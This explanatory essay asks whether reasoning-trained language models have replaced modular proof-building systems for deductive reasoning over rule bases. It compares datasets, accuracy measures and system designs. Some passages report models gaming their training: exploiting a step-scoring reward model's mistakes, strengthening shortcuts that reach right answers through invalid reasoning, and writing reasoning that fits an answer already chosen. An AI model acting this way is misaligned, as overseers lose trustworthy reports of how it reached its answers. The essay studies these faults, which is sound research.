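# Have reasoning-trained models made modular proof-building reasoners obsolete?

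## Rule bases, proofs and the systems compared

Deductive reasoning means drawing conclusions that must be true if the premises are true. Computers have done it since the 1950s, starting with programs such as Newell and Simon's Logic Theorist (1956). Those programs needed premises written in a formal language, and real knowledge proved hard to translate into one. Language models, which are neural networks trained on large amounts of text, accept premises in plain English. In *Transformers as Soft Reasoners over Language*, Clark, Tafjord and Richardson (2020) trained one to read a short list of facts and rules and judge whether further statements were true or false. It was right about 99% of the time.

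An answer of just "true" gives a reader no reasoning to check, so researchers went on to build systems that also output the derivation, often by dividing the work among several language-model calls. Single models that write out long reasoning before they answer, starting with OpenAI's o1 in 2024 and DeepSeek-R1 in 2025, take on the same questions without dividing the work this way. Whether they have made the older systems obsolete depends on what those systems were meant to do.

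### A small rule base

Most of the evidence comes from generated rule bases. For each one, a program writes a set of facts and if-then rules, together with questions and their correct answers and proofs. The example below is smaller than most but has the usual structure.

- F1. Anne is cold.
- F2. Anne is big.
- R1. Cold people are rough.
- R2. People who are rough and big are red.
- R3. Red people are kind.
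- R4. Green people are quiet.

Is Anne kind? Three steps settle it:

1. Anne is rough. (F1, R1)
2. Anne is red. (step 1, F2, R2)
3. Anne is kind. (step 2, R3)

This list is a proof because each step cites the facts, rules or earlier steps from which it follows. A reader can check step 2 using only step 1, F2 and R2. A small conventional program called a proof checker can do the same job, accepting a proof only if every step follows by a permitted rule. This proof does not use R4. Dataset builders deliberately include unused rules like it, called distractors, so that a system has to pick out what is relevant.

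"Anne is quiet" cannot be proved, because only R4 leads to "quiet", R4 needs Anne to be green, and nothing in the rule base makes her green. Under the closed-world assumption, whatever does not follow from the rule base is false, so the answer is false. Under the open-world assumption, a missing fact may still be true, so the answer is unknown. The closed-world assumption suits a complete record such as a train timetable, where an unlisted train does not run, while the open-world assumption suits most other texts.

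| Statement | Closed world | Open world | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anne is cold | True | True | 0 |
| Anne is red | True | True | 2 |
| Anne is kind | True | True | 3 |
| Anne is not kind | False | False | 3 |
| Anne is quiet | False | Unknown | no proof |
| Anne is not quiet | True | Unknown | no proof |

As the last row implies, a rule about people who are not quiet would apply to Anne in a closed world, and a proof that used it would depend on the absence of a fact. To confirm that absence, a checker has to search the whole rule base, not just the lines the step cites.

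Depth is the number of inference steps on the longest path from the given facts to the conclusion in the shortest proof. It can be smaller than the total number of steps. Replacing F2 with "Anne is tall" and adding the rule "tall people are big" lengthens the proof that Anne is kind to four steps, but its depth is still 3 because "rough" and "big" do not depend on each other. Clark and colleagues gave questions without a proof the depth at which the search for a proof fails, while some later work puts them in a separate class. Two published scores "at depth 5" may therefore cover slightly different sets of questions.

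### Four datasets

Four collections of generated rule bases recur in this research. The oldest is RuleTaker, from Clark and colleagues. Their program draws 1 to 16 facts and 1 to 9 rules at random, derives everything that follows, and turns the logic into English with templates. The questions go to depth 5, and each is labeled true or false under the closed-world assumption.

In *ProofWriter*, Tafjord, Dalvi Mishra and Clark (2020) regenerated these rule bases after finding some faults in the original handling of negation, and added an open-world version with "unknown" as a third label. The questions again go up to depth 5. Each provable question comes with all its possible proofs, sometimes more than 3,000, and the proofs cite numbered sentences much as Anne's does.

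*Language Models Are Greedy Reasoners* (Saparov and He, 2022) introduced PrOntoQA, which builds each question from a small made-up hierarchy of kinds and properties. It uses invented words such as "wumpus" so that a model cannot answer from what it already knows about cats and mammals. Every question has exactly one proof, a plain chain of 1, 3 or 5 steps, and is labelled true or false. When Saparov and He replaced the invented words with real categories in true relations, the best model of the time did much better, and did no worse at 5 steps than at 3, apparently because it could skip steps it already knew.

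ProverQA, the newest of the four, has less mechanical English. In *Large Language Models Meet Symbolic Provers for Logical Reasoning Evaluation*, Qi, Ma and colleagues (2025) fix the truth value of the conclusion and work backwards, using the theorem prover Prover9 to compute what the premises must be. The language model Llama 3.1 70B then words the result to fit a short background story. The 1,500 questions are labelled true, false or uncertain and are split equally into groups of 1–2, 3–5 and 6–9 reasoning steps, which count steps rather than depth. Removing the distractors raised GPT-4o's accuracy on the hardest group from 50% to 57.4%.

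None of these proofs is very deep. Al-Negheimish, Ilieva and Kim (2026) point out in *Probing for Long-Horizon Deductive Reasoning Capabilities in Language Models with Prolog* that ProofWriter and PrOntoQA both stop at depth five. Their own test, written in the logic programming language Prolog, runs to depth 22.

### Right answers and valid proofs

Label accuracy is the share of questions for which a system gives the correct label. Proof accuracy is the share for which the label is correct and every step of the supporting proof is valid. Proof accuracy therefore cannot exceed label accuracy, and it can be much lower.

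Suppose a system answers that Anne is kind because she is cold and cold people are kind. The label is right, but the rule base contains no such rule. Or suppose it reasons that Anne is rough, so she is red, and red people are kind. Every sentence in that argument is true of Anne, but the argument omits a condition of R2, and its label is right only because Anne happens to be big (F2). If F2 were deleted from the rule base, the same argument would still produce "true", but the correct answer in an open world would be "unknown".

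Both faults appear in real output. In *LAMBADA*, Kazemi, Kim and colleagues (2022) manually checked the reasoning of a large model, prompted to reason step by step, on 50 depth-5 ProofWriter questions it had labelled correctly. Only 28% of the proofs were correct. In 48% of the cases the model had invented a fact or a rule, and in others it had overlooked a condition or drawn a conclusion that did not follow. The researchers suspect that a model could do well by guessing from the wording, because statements with "not" in them were mostly false. The model tested predates reasoning training, so the 28% figure is little evidence about current models, but it shows that label accuracy and proof accuracy can differ widely. They also differed for PRover, an earlier system built specifically to output proofs. In the comparison by Tafjord and colleagues, it labelled 99.3% of the deepest questions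 correctly but got 65.1% of the proofs right, under a strict rule that the proof had to match a correct one exactly.

How strictly to grade a proof is debatable. Saparov and He computed four versions of proof accuracy, which Anne's proof can illustrate. The strictest requires each step to apply one rule once. A second also allows a system to go directly from F1 and F2 to "Anne is red". A third instead allows it to merge R2 and R3 into a new rule, "people who are rough and big are kind". The loosest allows both. Across 48 experiments with models of the GPT-3 generation, label accuracy tracked the loosest version best and the strictest poorly. Saparov and He concluded that label accuracy is a reasonable measure of reasoning after all.

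In *LogicTree*, He and Roy (2025) argue that checking labels is not enough, because models can reach the right conclusion through invented premises or chance correlations, and they verified every proof by hand. Differences in the data may explain part of the disagreement. Saparov and He added sentences to PrOntoQA specifically to block shortcuts, whereas ProofWriter seems to contain some. Both groups judge only the chain that supports the answer and do not penalize a false start that the model later abandons.

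Unknown answers fit this scheme badly. A list of steps can't prove that Anne's quietness is unknown, because one would have to show that every route to "quiet" and to "not quiet" fails. ProofWriter records the proof in such cases as "None", so a system that gets the label right automatically gets the proof right too. Tafjord and colleagues' answer and proof scores for unprovable questions are therefore identical. A system can still reach the right answer for a bad reason. Al-Negheimish and colleagues made queries unprovable by spoiling a single fact. At depth 22, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 correctly answered "unprovable" 84 times, but it named the fact that was actually missing in only 34 of the summaries of its reasoning.

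### Three kinds of system

A modular prover uses separate language-model calls to select premises, infer single steps and test whether the proof is complete, under a fixed search algorithm. The basic design comes from *Selection-Inference* (Creswell, Shanahan and Higgins, 2022). Given Anne's rule base, its selection module would receive all the facts and rules, along with the question, and pick F1 and R1. The inference module would receive only those two sentences, without the question, and write "Anne is rough", which would be added to the facts for the next round. When Creswell and colleagues let the selection module write freely, it often made up facts, so they had the model score the existing sentences and took the highest-scoring one. *Faithful Reasoning Using Large Language Models* (Creswell and Shanahan, 2022) also restricts selections to the given text. *Selection-Inference* had no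 test for completion and stopped after a set number of rounds. Later designs have more modules. Kazemi and colleagues use four that work backwards from the question. He and Roy use four that work forwards, one of which compares each new fact with the question to see whether the proof is complete.

In a solver pipeline, a language model translates the problem into formal logic and a conventional logic program finds the answer. *Logic-LM* (Pan, Albalak and colleagues, 2023) used the rule engine Pyke for ProofWriter and PrOntoQA, and Prover9 for problems in fuller first-order logic. R2 would become something like Rough(x) ∧ Big(x) → Red(x), and the solver would then do the deduction without the language model. The paper states that this reasoning is faithful as long as the translation is correct. If the model wrote "rough or big" in R2, the solver would still correctly derive that Anne is kind,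 but from a rule that nobody stated. Logic-LM feeds the solver's error messages back to the model for repair, but a mistranslation that is well-formed logic raises no error.

An end-to-end reasoning model is a single language model trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts, to write long reasoning before it answers. It gets the whole rule base and the question at once, and no outside module chooses its premises or decides when it stops. The reasoning it writes is called its chain of thought. Older models also wrote chains of thought if the prompt showed them worked examples. Many published comparisons with modular provers use those older models as the baseline, so the kind of model that lost matters when interpreting each result. A chain of thought may contain a proof, but it may also digress, skip citations, or contradict itself and then correct the mistake. Outsiders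 can't always read it, either. GPT-5.5, one of the eight reasoning models that Al-Negheimish and colleagues tested, shows users only a summary.

### Three questions in one

The question of whether end-to-end reasoning models have replaced modular provers has three parts. The first is whether finding the answer still requires modules. The second is whether anyone still needs a proof if the answer is nearly always right. If they do, the third is whether a program must check the proof or whether it is enough for a person or another language model to read it.

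Existing systems combine modules, written proofs and step checking in different ways. One version of ProofWriter outputs the answer and the complete proof in a single pass, so a proof does not require modules. Tafjord and colleagues worried that the model might write such a proof after the fact, unrelated to how it reached its label, so they checked each step by giving it back to the same model as a separate question. Saparov and He went further with single models, using a program to parse the chain of thought into logic and test every step mechanically. This worked because PrOntoQA's sentences follow a very simple grammar. Selection-Inference has modules and a written proof but no checker, so if the inference module writes a sentence that does not follow from its two premises, the sentence is still added to the facts. In a solver pipeline, a program guarantees that the steps follow from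 the formalization, but not that the formalization matches the English.

Comparing label accuracy therefore resolves only the question about modules. If an end-to-end model labels more statements correctly than a modular prover, someone who needs only the labels can drop the prover. Someone who has to justify a particular answer to an auditor still needs to know whether the model can supply a valid proof of it, and who or what will check the proof.

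## The case that end-to-end reasoning models have replaced the pipelines

The claim that end-to-end reasoning models have made modular provers obsolete is an inference from broader claims, mainly those in an essay on the history of AI that predates modular provers and two reports on the first reasoning models that don't discuss them. The closest published statements are about similar designs. Wang, Seggoju and Paschke (2026), in *Empirical Analysis of Chain-of-Thought and Solver-Augmented Large Language Models for Deductive Reasoning*, call the self-contained model "dominant in industry practice", but they compare it with solver pipelines, not modular provers. *OpenAI Forges Chains of Thought*, a news item from the teaching company DeepLearning.AI, presents o1's training as an alternative to agentic workflows, in which a program repeatedly calls a model to reflect on its output and revise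 it.

On this view, researchers split deduction into modules because the language models of 2022 handled single inferences fairly well but failed to chain several together. Training has since taught single models to chain inferences, so the split now adds overhead and new places to fail without producing more correct answers.

### The argument from scale

In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) reviews 70 years of AI research and concludes that "building in how we think we think does not work in the long run". Researchers repeatedly built their own understanding of a problem into a program, which helped at first, but progress then stalled and a method that relied on more computation eventually overtook it. In chess, massive search beat the world champion in 1997, to the dismay of most computer-chess researchers, who had been encoding human knowledge of the game. The same happened in Go 20 years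 later. In speech recognition, statistical models beat systems built on knowledge of words, phonemes and the vocal tract.

A modular prover looks like a clear case of what Sutton warns against. Its designers divided the work in advance, much as a logic teacher might explain proof to a class. Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher who worked on o1, makes a similar complaint about systems of several interacting models. In Latent Space's interview *Scaling Test Time Compute to Multi-Agent Civilizations*, he calls many past approaches "very heuristic" and out of step with Sutton's lesson.

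Sutton's essay applies imperfectly to modular provers. He names search and learning as the two methods that keep improving with more computation, and a modular prover uses search. The winning chess programs also ran search algorithms that people had written. The essay therefore counts against hand-designed roles and prompts more than against explicit search. It also addresses only performance, not the need for proofs.

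### Training on final answers

In OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), the company reported that o1's accuracy rose steadily with more reinforcement learning and with more time to think, but it did not publish the training method. The Chinese company DeepSeek did publish one. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, describe a first model, R1-Zero, which learned to reason from little more than whether its final answers were right. For each question, training has four steps:

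1. The model writes 16 separate attempts, each with reasoning followed by a final answer. Because it picks its words partly at random, the attempts differ.
2. A program scores each attempt by comparing the final answer with the correct one. It also gives credit for putting the reasoning between the required markers, but it ignores what the reasoning says.
3. The program compares each score with the rest of the group. An attempt's advantage is its score minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation.
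4. An update to the model makes attempts with a positive advantage likelier and those with a negative advantage less likely, within limits that keep any one update small.

If 4 of the 16 attempts are right, and right answers score 1 and wrong ones 0, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each right attempt then has an advantage of about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If 12 are right, those advantages are about 0.58 and −1.73. Rare successes on hard questions therefore have the strongest effect. If all 16 attempts are right, or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

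Over 10,400 training steps of 32 questions each, R1-Zero's accuracy on the AIME, an American high-school mathematics contest, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. DeepSeek's rule-based rewards covered logical reasoning as well as mathematics and code. Generated rule bases suit this method well because they come with answers and the supply is unlimited.

### How a score on the answer can teach search

Suppose a model in training tries twice to answer whether Anne is kind, under the open-world assumption. Both times it works backwards: to be kind she must be red, and to be red she must be rough and big. It finds that she is big but sees no fact that she is rough. In the first attempt it stops there, answers "unknown" and scores 0. In the second it writes "wait", looks for a rule that would make her rough, finds R1, answers "true" and scores 1. The training update then makes all the text of the second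 attempt more likely, including the decision to keep looking. Other rule bases have different names and properties, but looking for another route raises the score there too, so the habit strengthens over thousands of questions. The same training also rewards picking relevant premises and recognizing when the question is settled, jobs that a modular prover assigns to separate calls.

DeepSeek's observations fit this account. R1-Zero wrote longer responses as training went on, and it more often revisited its steps and explored alternatives. At one point its use of the word "wait" rose suddenly. OpenAI reports that o1 learned to correct mistakes, break hard steps into easier ones and try a different approach when the current one wasn't working.

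Searching inside one chain of thought also seems to work better than drawing many separate answers from an ordinary model. On a set of 2024 contest problems, R1 solved 61.8% with an average of 8,793 tokens (word fragments) of reasoning, while GPT-4o solved 24.7% with 711. Taking the most common of 16 GPT-4o answers used more tokens than R1 and barely improved GPT-4o's score. Guo and colleagues explain that separate samples cannot build on one another, whereas a model can return to an earlier mistake within a long chain.

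Reasoning training needs a capable model to start from. In DeepSeek's early experiments, models with 7 and 16 billion parameters made no meaningful progress on the AIME, while models with 32 billion or more did. Brown, in the Latent Space interview, compares reasoning training on GPT-2 to asking a pigeon to think hard about chess. A lecture in the RLHF Book's *The Rise of Reasoning Models* dates the first good enough models to about 2024. On this view, building modular provers made sense with the models available at the time, but newer models have removed the reason for it.

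### What DeepSeek tried and dropped

Guo and colleagues also describe two methods they tried early on without success. Defenders of end-to-end training can cite these failures because both methods resemble parts of a modular prover.

One was a process reward model, a second neural network that scores each intermediate step. The researchers found it hard to define a step in general reasoning and hard to decide whether a given step was correct, since automatic labeling was unreliable and human labeling did not scale. The model in training also learned to exploit the scorer's mistakes. The other was Monte Carlo tree search, used in the Go program AlphaGo, which explores many continuations of a partial solution and concentrates on the promising ones. The researchers had the model mark off its steps, searched over them using a value model (a network that estimates how promising a partial answer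 is), trained both networks on the results and repeated the cycle. Because text allows exponentially more continuations than a board game, they capped the number of branches, which could leave the search stuck on a mediocre solution. The value model, which guided every step, was also hard to train.

Most of these difficulties disappear on a generated rule base. Steps are well defined, and an ordinary program can check the proofs, so the model has no neural checker to learn to fool. The search is also small. From Anne's two facts and four rules, the only new conclusion available at the start is that she is rough. DeepSeek's failures are therefore weak evidence about rule bases, though they are good evidence about open-ended mathematics.

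Guo and colleagues warn that their failures do not show that the methods cannot produce good reasoning models. They found a step scorer useful for ranking finished answers and accept that tree search can help when a model is answering questions. Other researchers have continued to work on both methods. *DeepSearch* (2025) adds tree search to training that rewards correct answers, and *PRISM-MCTS* (Cheng, Tian and colleagues, 2026) combines tree search with a step scorer and a memory that the search branches share.

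Outside help also improved o1, which averaged 74% on the 2024 AIME with one attempt per problem and 93% when a learned scoring function ranked 1,000 attempts. *RL for LLMs* (Brown, 2026) reports that by 2026, scaffolds (programs that organize many model calls) were running for days or weeks. Since structure around a model still helps, the case against modular provers has to be that a single deduction no longer needs to be split into fixed parts.

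### What fixed modules cost

In a modular prover, later modules inherit earlier mistakes. If the selection module in Selection-Inference leaves out F2, the inference module cannot detect the omission. If each call is right 98% of the time and errors are independent, a three-step proof with two calls per step is correct about 89% of the time, and a ten-step proof about 67%. A single model that has the whole text can reread R2 and correct the step. It may also fail to do so. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that DeepSeek-R1 sometimes gets stuck in a wrong line of reasoning. Solver pipelines usually go wrong when translating English into logic. Wang and colleagues find that once mid-sized models reliably write well-formed logic, most of the remaining errors are formalizations that do not match the English.

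Pipelines also have to be adapted to their data. Wang and colleagues used a separate translation prompt for each dataset, while the end-to-end models got only a minimal instruction such as "let's think step by step". Worked examples in the prompt consistently made R1 worse, so a prover that prompts its modules with such examples may gain little from using a reasoning model in them.

A module that scores sentences as possible premises also needs its input as a list, with one fact or rule per sentence. Generated rule bases already have this form, but a lease may spread one rule over three clauses and put one of its conditions in a definition ten pages earlier. Somebody has to extract the rules before a modular prover can start, whereas an end-to-end model can take the lease as it stands. This argument rests on the designs alone and does not establish that the model would read the lease correctly.

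The benefit of external tools seems to shrink as models improve. In 2023, Pan and colleagues reported sizable gains from adding a solver. With newer models such as Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, Wang and colleagues typically find a gain of less than one percentage point on standard benchmarks, including ProofWriter and PrOntoQA, where scores are already close to perfect. This is indirect evidence about modular provers, because a solver is a different kind of help and no method can add much to scores that high.

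### Two attempts, one reward

Answer-only training gives the same reward to a valid proof and an invalid one that happens to reach the right answer, which is a weakness. If a model makes four attempts at deciding whether Anne is kind, every attempt with the correct answer earns the same reward, even if its reasoning is wrong.

| Attempt | Reasoning | Answer | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
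| A | Cold, so rough (R1). Rough and big, so red (R2). Red, so kind (R3). | True | 1 | +1 |
| B | Anne is big (F2). Big people are kind. So she is kind. | True | 1 | +1 |
| C | No fact makes Anne rough, so nothing follows. | Unknown | 0 | −1 |
| D | Anne is not red, so she is not kind. | False | 0 | −1 |

Attempt B uses a rule that nobody stated, yet it earns the same reward and the same advantage as attempt A.

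Defenders reply that the model trains on many varied problems besides Anne's. In another, Bob is big but no rule makes him kind, so the right answer to whether he is kind is "unknown". A model that invents the rule that big people are kind answers "true" and scores 0, while one that deduces validly scores 1. Across many such problems, invalid habits fail more often and disappear.

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, turn this reply into a theorem. Let p be the share of attempts with valid reasoning, α the chance that a valid attempt reaches the right answer, β the same chance for an invalid attempt, and σ the standard deviation of the rewards. With many attempts per question, the average advantages approach:

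- valid reasoning: (1 − p)(α − β)/σ
- invalid reasoning: −p(α − β)/σ

If α is greater than β, the first is positive and the second negative, so training raises p even though the reward is not based on the reasoning. In the researchers' training run on mathematics problems, the share of right answers with valid reasoning, as judged by another language model, rose from the earliest steps. However, many right answers still had flawed reasoning late in training.

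The average advantage of valid reasoning depends on the gap between α and β, which tends to be small for questions with two or three possible labels. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so bad reasoning rarely reaches the right one, but random guessing gets about half of true-or-false questions right. With p = 0.4 and α = 0.95, valid reasoning has an average advantage of about 0.58 when β is 0.5, but only about 0.11 if shortcuts in the data raise β to 0.9.

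The theorem also averages over all invalid reasoning, and a particular shortcut can be right more often than that average. When β is 0.5, the group as a whole is right 68% of the time. Kazemi and colleagues suspected that answering "false" whenever a statement contains "not" would work on ProofWriter. If that shortcut were right 80% of the time, it would have a positive advantage, and training would strengthen it. Wen and colleagues concede that their assumption can fail in this way. The reply therefore holds only if the training problems are varied enough that no shortcut does nearly as well as valid deduction.

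It also needs the answer to come from the written reasoning. In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter model on 40 kinds of puzzle, rewarding it for right answers. They measured how much the answer depended on the reasoning by cutting the reasoning short and seeing whether the answer changed. Accuracy generally rose, but on 19 of the tasks the answer came to depend less on the reasoning. Where the reasoning mattered least, training the model to answer without reasoning worked about as well. On such tasks, a reward for right answers does little to favour valid reasoning over invalid. But the model is far smaller than those on which DeepSeek's method succeeded, and on tasks where accuracy rose by more than 50 points, the answer came to depend more on the reasoning. Adding a reward for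 the reasoning itself also corrected the problem without reducing accuracy.

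## The case for building the proof from modules

Even a model trained with rewards for good reasoning has access to the question while it writes every step. If it settles on an answer early, it can write steps that lead to that answer whether or not they follow logically. Several modular provers reduce this risk by hiding the question from the module that draws conclusions.

Their designers also had a practical motive, because language models at the time were bad at chaining inferences. In 2022, Creswell and colleagues tested models on a set of reasoning tasks, and a 280-billion-parameter model averaged only 13.6% above chance on the 38 multiple-choice tasks. Reasoning training has weakened this motive, but the worry about the question remains because a stronger model can also write its reasoning to fit an answer it has already reached.

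### Selection-Inference

Asked whether Anne is kind, Selection-Inference takes three rounds:

1. The selection module scores each sentence by how probable the language model makes it as the next text, and takes the best, say R1. It then scores the sentences again with R1 in place and takes F1. From these two sentences alone, the inference module writes "Anne is rough".
2. Selection takes R2, "Anne is rough" and F2. Inference writes "Anne is red".
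3. Selection takes R3 and "Anne is red". Inference writes "Anne is kind".

The program stops there because Creswell and colleagues ran it for as many rounds as the question's depth. It answers "true" if one of the conclusions matches the statement and "false" otherwise, so it also answers "false" when it fails to derive a true statement. Creswell and colleagues left out questions whose answer is "unknown".

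A useless conclusion uses up a round, although later rounds can still find the right one. Kazemi and colleagues looked at depth-5 ProofWriter questions on which Selection-Inference had missed an existing proof. Its five conclusions were all different in only 29% of these questions and all the same in 7%. They also note that the selection module picks sentences one at a time, so it cannot correct a wrong first choice within a round.

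*Faithful Reasoning Using Large Language Models* adds two modules. After each round, a "halter" reads the newest conclusion and the question, then either answers or returns "unknown", which starts another round. A "value function" scores unfinished proofs so the program can develop several at once and drop the weak ones. The selection module now writes only sentence numbers, and the program fills in the sentences. When the system answered a ProofWriter question instead of ending on "unknown", it was almost always right, at every depth.

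### LAMBADA

LAMBADA works backwards, from the statement in question to the facts that would support it. It treats "Anne is kind" as a goal and replaces it with simpler goals:

1. **Anne is kind.** The fact-check module finds no fact that settles this. Rule selection picks R3, the only rule that ends in "kind", and goal decomposition turns R3's condition into a new goal.
2. **Anne is red.** No fact settles this either. R2 ends in "red" and has two conditions, so there are now two goals.
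3. **Anne is rough.** Again no fact settles it, and R1 leads to the goal "Anne is cold". F1 proves that, and so proves that Anne is rough.
4. **Anne is big.** F2 proves this. Both conditions of R2 now hold, so Anne is red, and by R3 she is kind.

A fourth module, sign agreement, compares the rule's conclusion with the goal. If the statement were "Anne is not kind", the search would be the same, but R3 concludes the opposite of the goal, so the answer would be "false". For "Anne is quiet", rule selection picks R4, which requires Anne to be green. No fact or rule shows that she is, so LAMBADA returns "unknown". It also returns "unknown" when it reaches a preset depth limit. A limit of two would stop it before it found that Anne is cold.

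This design considers one goal at a time and compares each rule with it separately, so it never has to find a combination of facts and rules that fit together. On depth-5 questions, LAMBADA needed about a twelfth as many model calls as Selection-Inference.

Kazemi and colleagues also tested whether the modules were necessary by prompting the same model, PaLM 540B, to write its whole proof backwards, from the goal to the facts. Those proofs were much worse than the ones it wrote forwards, so the backward direction alone did not explain LAMBADA's success. But PaLM had no reasoning training, so a current model might do better.

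### LogicTree

LogicTree, by He and Roy, returns to working forwards. It stores all known facts and records how it derived each new one, and it follows one line of reasoning as far as it will go before trying another (depth-first search).

1. The verification module compares F1 and F2 with "Anne is kind". Neither settles it.
2. The program picks a fact to start from, say F1. Forward selection receives F1 and the four rules and returns R1. Derivation receives F1 and R1 and returns "Anne is rough".
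3. Forward selection receives "Anne is rough" and returns R2. Derivation cannot apply R2, since nothing it received says that Anne is big, and it reports that it has only some of the required facts.
4. This report triggers backward selection, which identifies "Anne is big" as the missing fact and finds it in the store. Derivation tries again with both facts and returns "Anne is red".
5. Forward selection returns R3, derivation returns "Anne is kind", and verification finds a match.

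To write the proof, the program looks up "Anne is kind" in its record, then "Anne is red", then "Anne is rough", until only given facts remain. The result is Anne's three-step proof, without the failed attempt at R2.

If the search had started from F2, forward selection would have returned R2, but backward selection would have failed to find "Anne is rough", and the program would have moved on to F1. For "Anne is quiet", LogicTree derives that Anne is rough, red and kind, runs out of new facts and answers "unknown".

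A search that ignores the question can waste effort on irrelevant conclusions. He and Roy therefore rank the facts and rules with spaCy, a conventional language-processing library, giving priority to facts about the same subject as the question and rules that share words with it. This ranking only sets the order of the search and doesn't generate any part of the proof.

### Withholding the question

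Suppose a single model has guessed that Anne is kind. After noting that she is big, it can write "big people are kind" and finish. An inference module that receives only F1 and R1 has no information about which conclusion would answer the question, so it can't work towards that conclusion. The system also takes its answer from the conclusions, so changing them would change the answer.

Creswell and colleagues call this kind of proof causal, in contrast to a rationalization that a model writes alongside or after its answer. *Correlation or Causation* (2025) makes a similar distinction for single models, between reasoning that leads to the answer and reasoning that only shares a cause with it. *FaiRR* (2022) describes a related prover with modules for choosing a rule, choosing facts and combining them. It claims that this design makes the answer depend on the proof.

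The modular provers differ in how much they withhold:

| System | Modules that receive the question or a goal derived from it | Modules that do not |
|---|---|---|
| Selection-Inference | Selection | Inference |
| Faithful Reasoning | Selection, halter, value function | Inference |
| LAMBADA | Fact check, rule selection, goal decomposition, sign agreement | Only the part of rule selection that lists each rule's conclusion |
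| LogicTree | Verification | Forward selection, derivation, backward selection |

The case for LAMBADA is therefore different. Kazemi and colleagues argue that its modules are "impervious" to accidental links between questions and labels because none of them predicts the label. For example, if most statements containing "not" are false, a module that only finds rules ending in "kind" cannot use that pattern.

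*Faithful Reasoning Using Large Language Models* defines what withholding the question can achieve. It calls a proof connected if every premise comes from the given text or an earlier step, and valid if it is connected and every conclusion follows from its premises. An argument that uses "big people are kind" is not connected. One that goes from "Anne is rough" straight to "Anne is red" is connected but invalid, because it omits F2. Writing sentence numbers prevents invented premises, except for occasional formatting failures. Validity also depends on the assumption that the inference module makes no mistakes.

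Creswell and Shanahan tested whether their system used its proofs by deleting the facts from ProofWriter questions and keeping only the rules that the proof needed. Their system's accuracy, with the halter but without the value function, fell from 78.3% to 29.5%. A single model of the same size that wrote a whole proof and then an answer fell only from 65.4% to 61.2%, so it had hardly been using the facts. In a similar test on school science questions, they swapped the supporting text for text from another question. With the wrong text, the modular system got 9.4% right and the single model got 30%.

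They also found that EntailmentWriter, an earlier single model that receives the statement to be proved, often ended with a conclusion that answered the question but did not follow from the sentences it had selected. Withholding the question should prevent this behaviour.

### Invalid steps in modular proofs

The deleted-facts test also provides evidence against the modular system. Without the facts, the system declined to answer 69.7% of the questions but answered the other 30.3%. It got 29.5% of all questions right, so nearly all the answers it gave were correct, although no valid proof of them was possible. It probably derived them from the rules alone. For example, if only R1, R2 and R3 remain, the selection module can pick R3 for a question about "kind", and the inference module can then write "Anne is kind" without any fact that she is red.

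In published examples, the inference module does much the same even when the facts are present. Creswell and Shanahan print the ten proofs that their value function scored highest. All ten reach the right answer, but three contain an invalid step. In one, a rule requires a single animal that is green and needs the mouse, but the system applies it to two animals, a green dog and a bald eagle that needs the mouse. In a low-scoring proof, the rule is that people who are red and kind are smart. The selection module supplies "Gary is kind" twice, and the inference module concludes that Gary is smart, which was the statement in question.

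The error is harder to notice in an example from the original Selection-Inference paper. A rule makes Erin white if she is smart and rough. The selected facts are that she is green and rough, but the inference module still concludes that she is white. She is white, but only because of another rule, under which all rough things are white. As in the argument about Anne that leaves out F2, the step is invalid even though its conclusion is true.

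In each case the inference module appears to have copied the rule's conclusion without checking its conditions, which it could do without the question. Because a rule states its conclusion, choosing the rule largely determines the next sentence, and in these systems the module that chooses the rule is given the question. Withholding the question from the inference module alone is therefore weaker protection than it seems.

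Defenders can reply that single reasoning steps are easy to learn. Creswell and colleagues' inference module passed 99% accuracy after only 300 training steps, and the one in *Faithful Reasoning* scored between 99.9% and 100% on ProofWriter. But *Faithful Reasoning* tested its module on correctly selected premises and trained it on steps from correct proofs. The training therefore included no cases where the right response was to draw no conclusion, as it is with the dog and the eagle.

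LogicTree deals with this more directly. The prompt for its derivation module includes instructions to return nothing unless every condition holds, along with an example of a rule with a missing condition. Forward selection doesn't receive the question either, so it cannot use the fact that R3 ends in "kind" as a reason to pick it. He and Roy found no invented premises in LogicTree's failed ProofWriter proofs, and they attribute this to restricting which modules receive the question. Their experiments with parts removed tested the fact store and the ranking, not this restriction, so they do not show how much it contributed. LogicTree still made some wrong derivations.

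LAMBADA's modules make mistakes too. In tests of about 100 examples each, the fact check module was right 94% of the time when it could use one fact, and nearly always when it could use two. Rule selection was the least accurate module, and a missed rule can make LAMBADA return "unknown" for a statement that has a proof.

### When selection follows a guess

A similar problem arises in text classifiers where a selector picks an excerpt and a predictor classifies the text from that excerpt alone. Storek, Subbiah and McKeown (2023), in *Unsupervised Selective Rationalization with Noise Injection*, point out that this design guarantees that the prediction relies only on the excerpt, but not that the excerpt is a plausible explanation. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) describes a "dominant selector" that has in effect already made the decision. For example,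 it might classify a text as negative because of the word "Iran" but pass on only the word "disappointed". The predictor then answers "negative", and a reader never learns that "Iran" was responsible. *The Irrationality of Neural Rationale Models* (2021) warns against assuming that such systems are interpretable by design.

A selection module could likewise guess from the wording that Anne is kind and then look for premises that lead there. This matters less for deduction, because the word "disappointed" only suggests that a text is negative, whereas F1, F2 and the first three rules prove that Anne is kind, regardless of why the module chose them. If the rule base is consistent and every step is valid, the system can't prove a false statement, whichever premises the module selects. Under the open-world assumption, a bad guess can at worst make the system miss a proof and answer "unknown".

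That answer comes with no proof, so readers could not tell from the output whether the search had been thorough or had used its rounds on irrelevant premises. A guess also weakens the claim that the proof explains the system's behaviour, because the proof would show why the answer is right but not what first led the system to it.

### Who checks the steps

This defence depends on every step being valid, and in these systems only neural networks check validity. LogicTree's verification module compares a new fact with the question but does not examine the step that produced it. The value function in *Faithful Reasoning* does score steps, but it was trained to score a valid step as incorrect if it lies off the shortest proof, so its scores mix validity with relevance. Three of the ten proofs it scored highest were invalid, and four of the five it scored lowest matched the dataset's proofs line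 by line. These proofs are from the extremes of the ranking and may not represent the rest.

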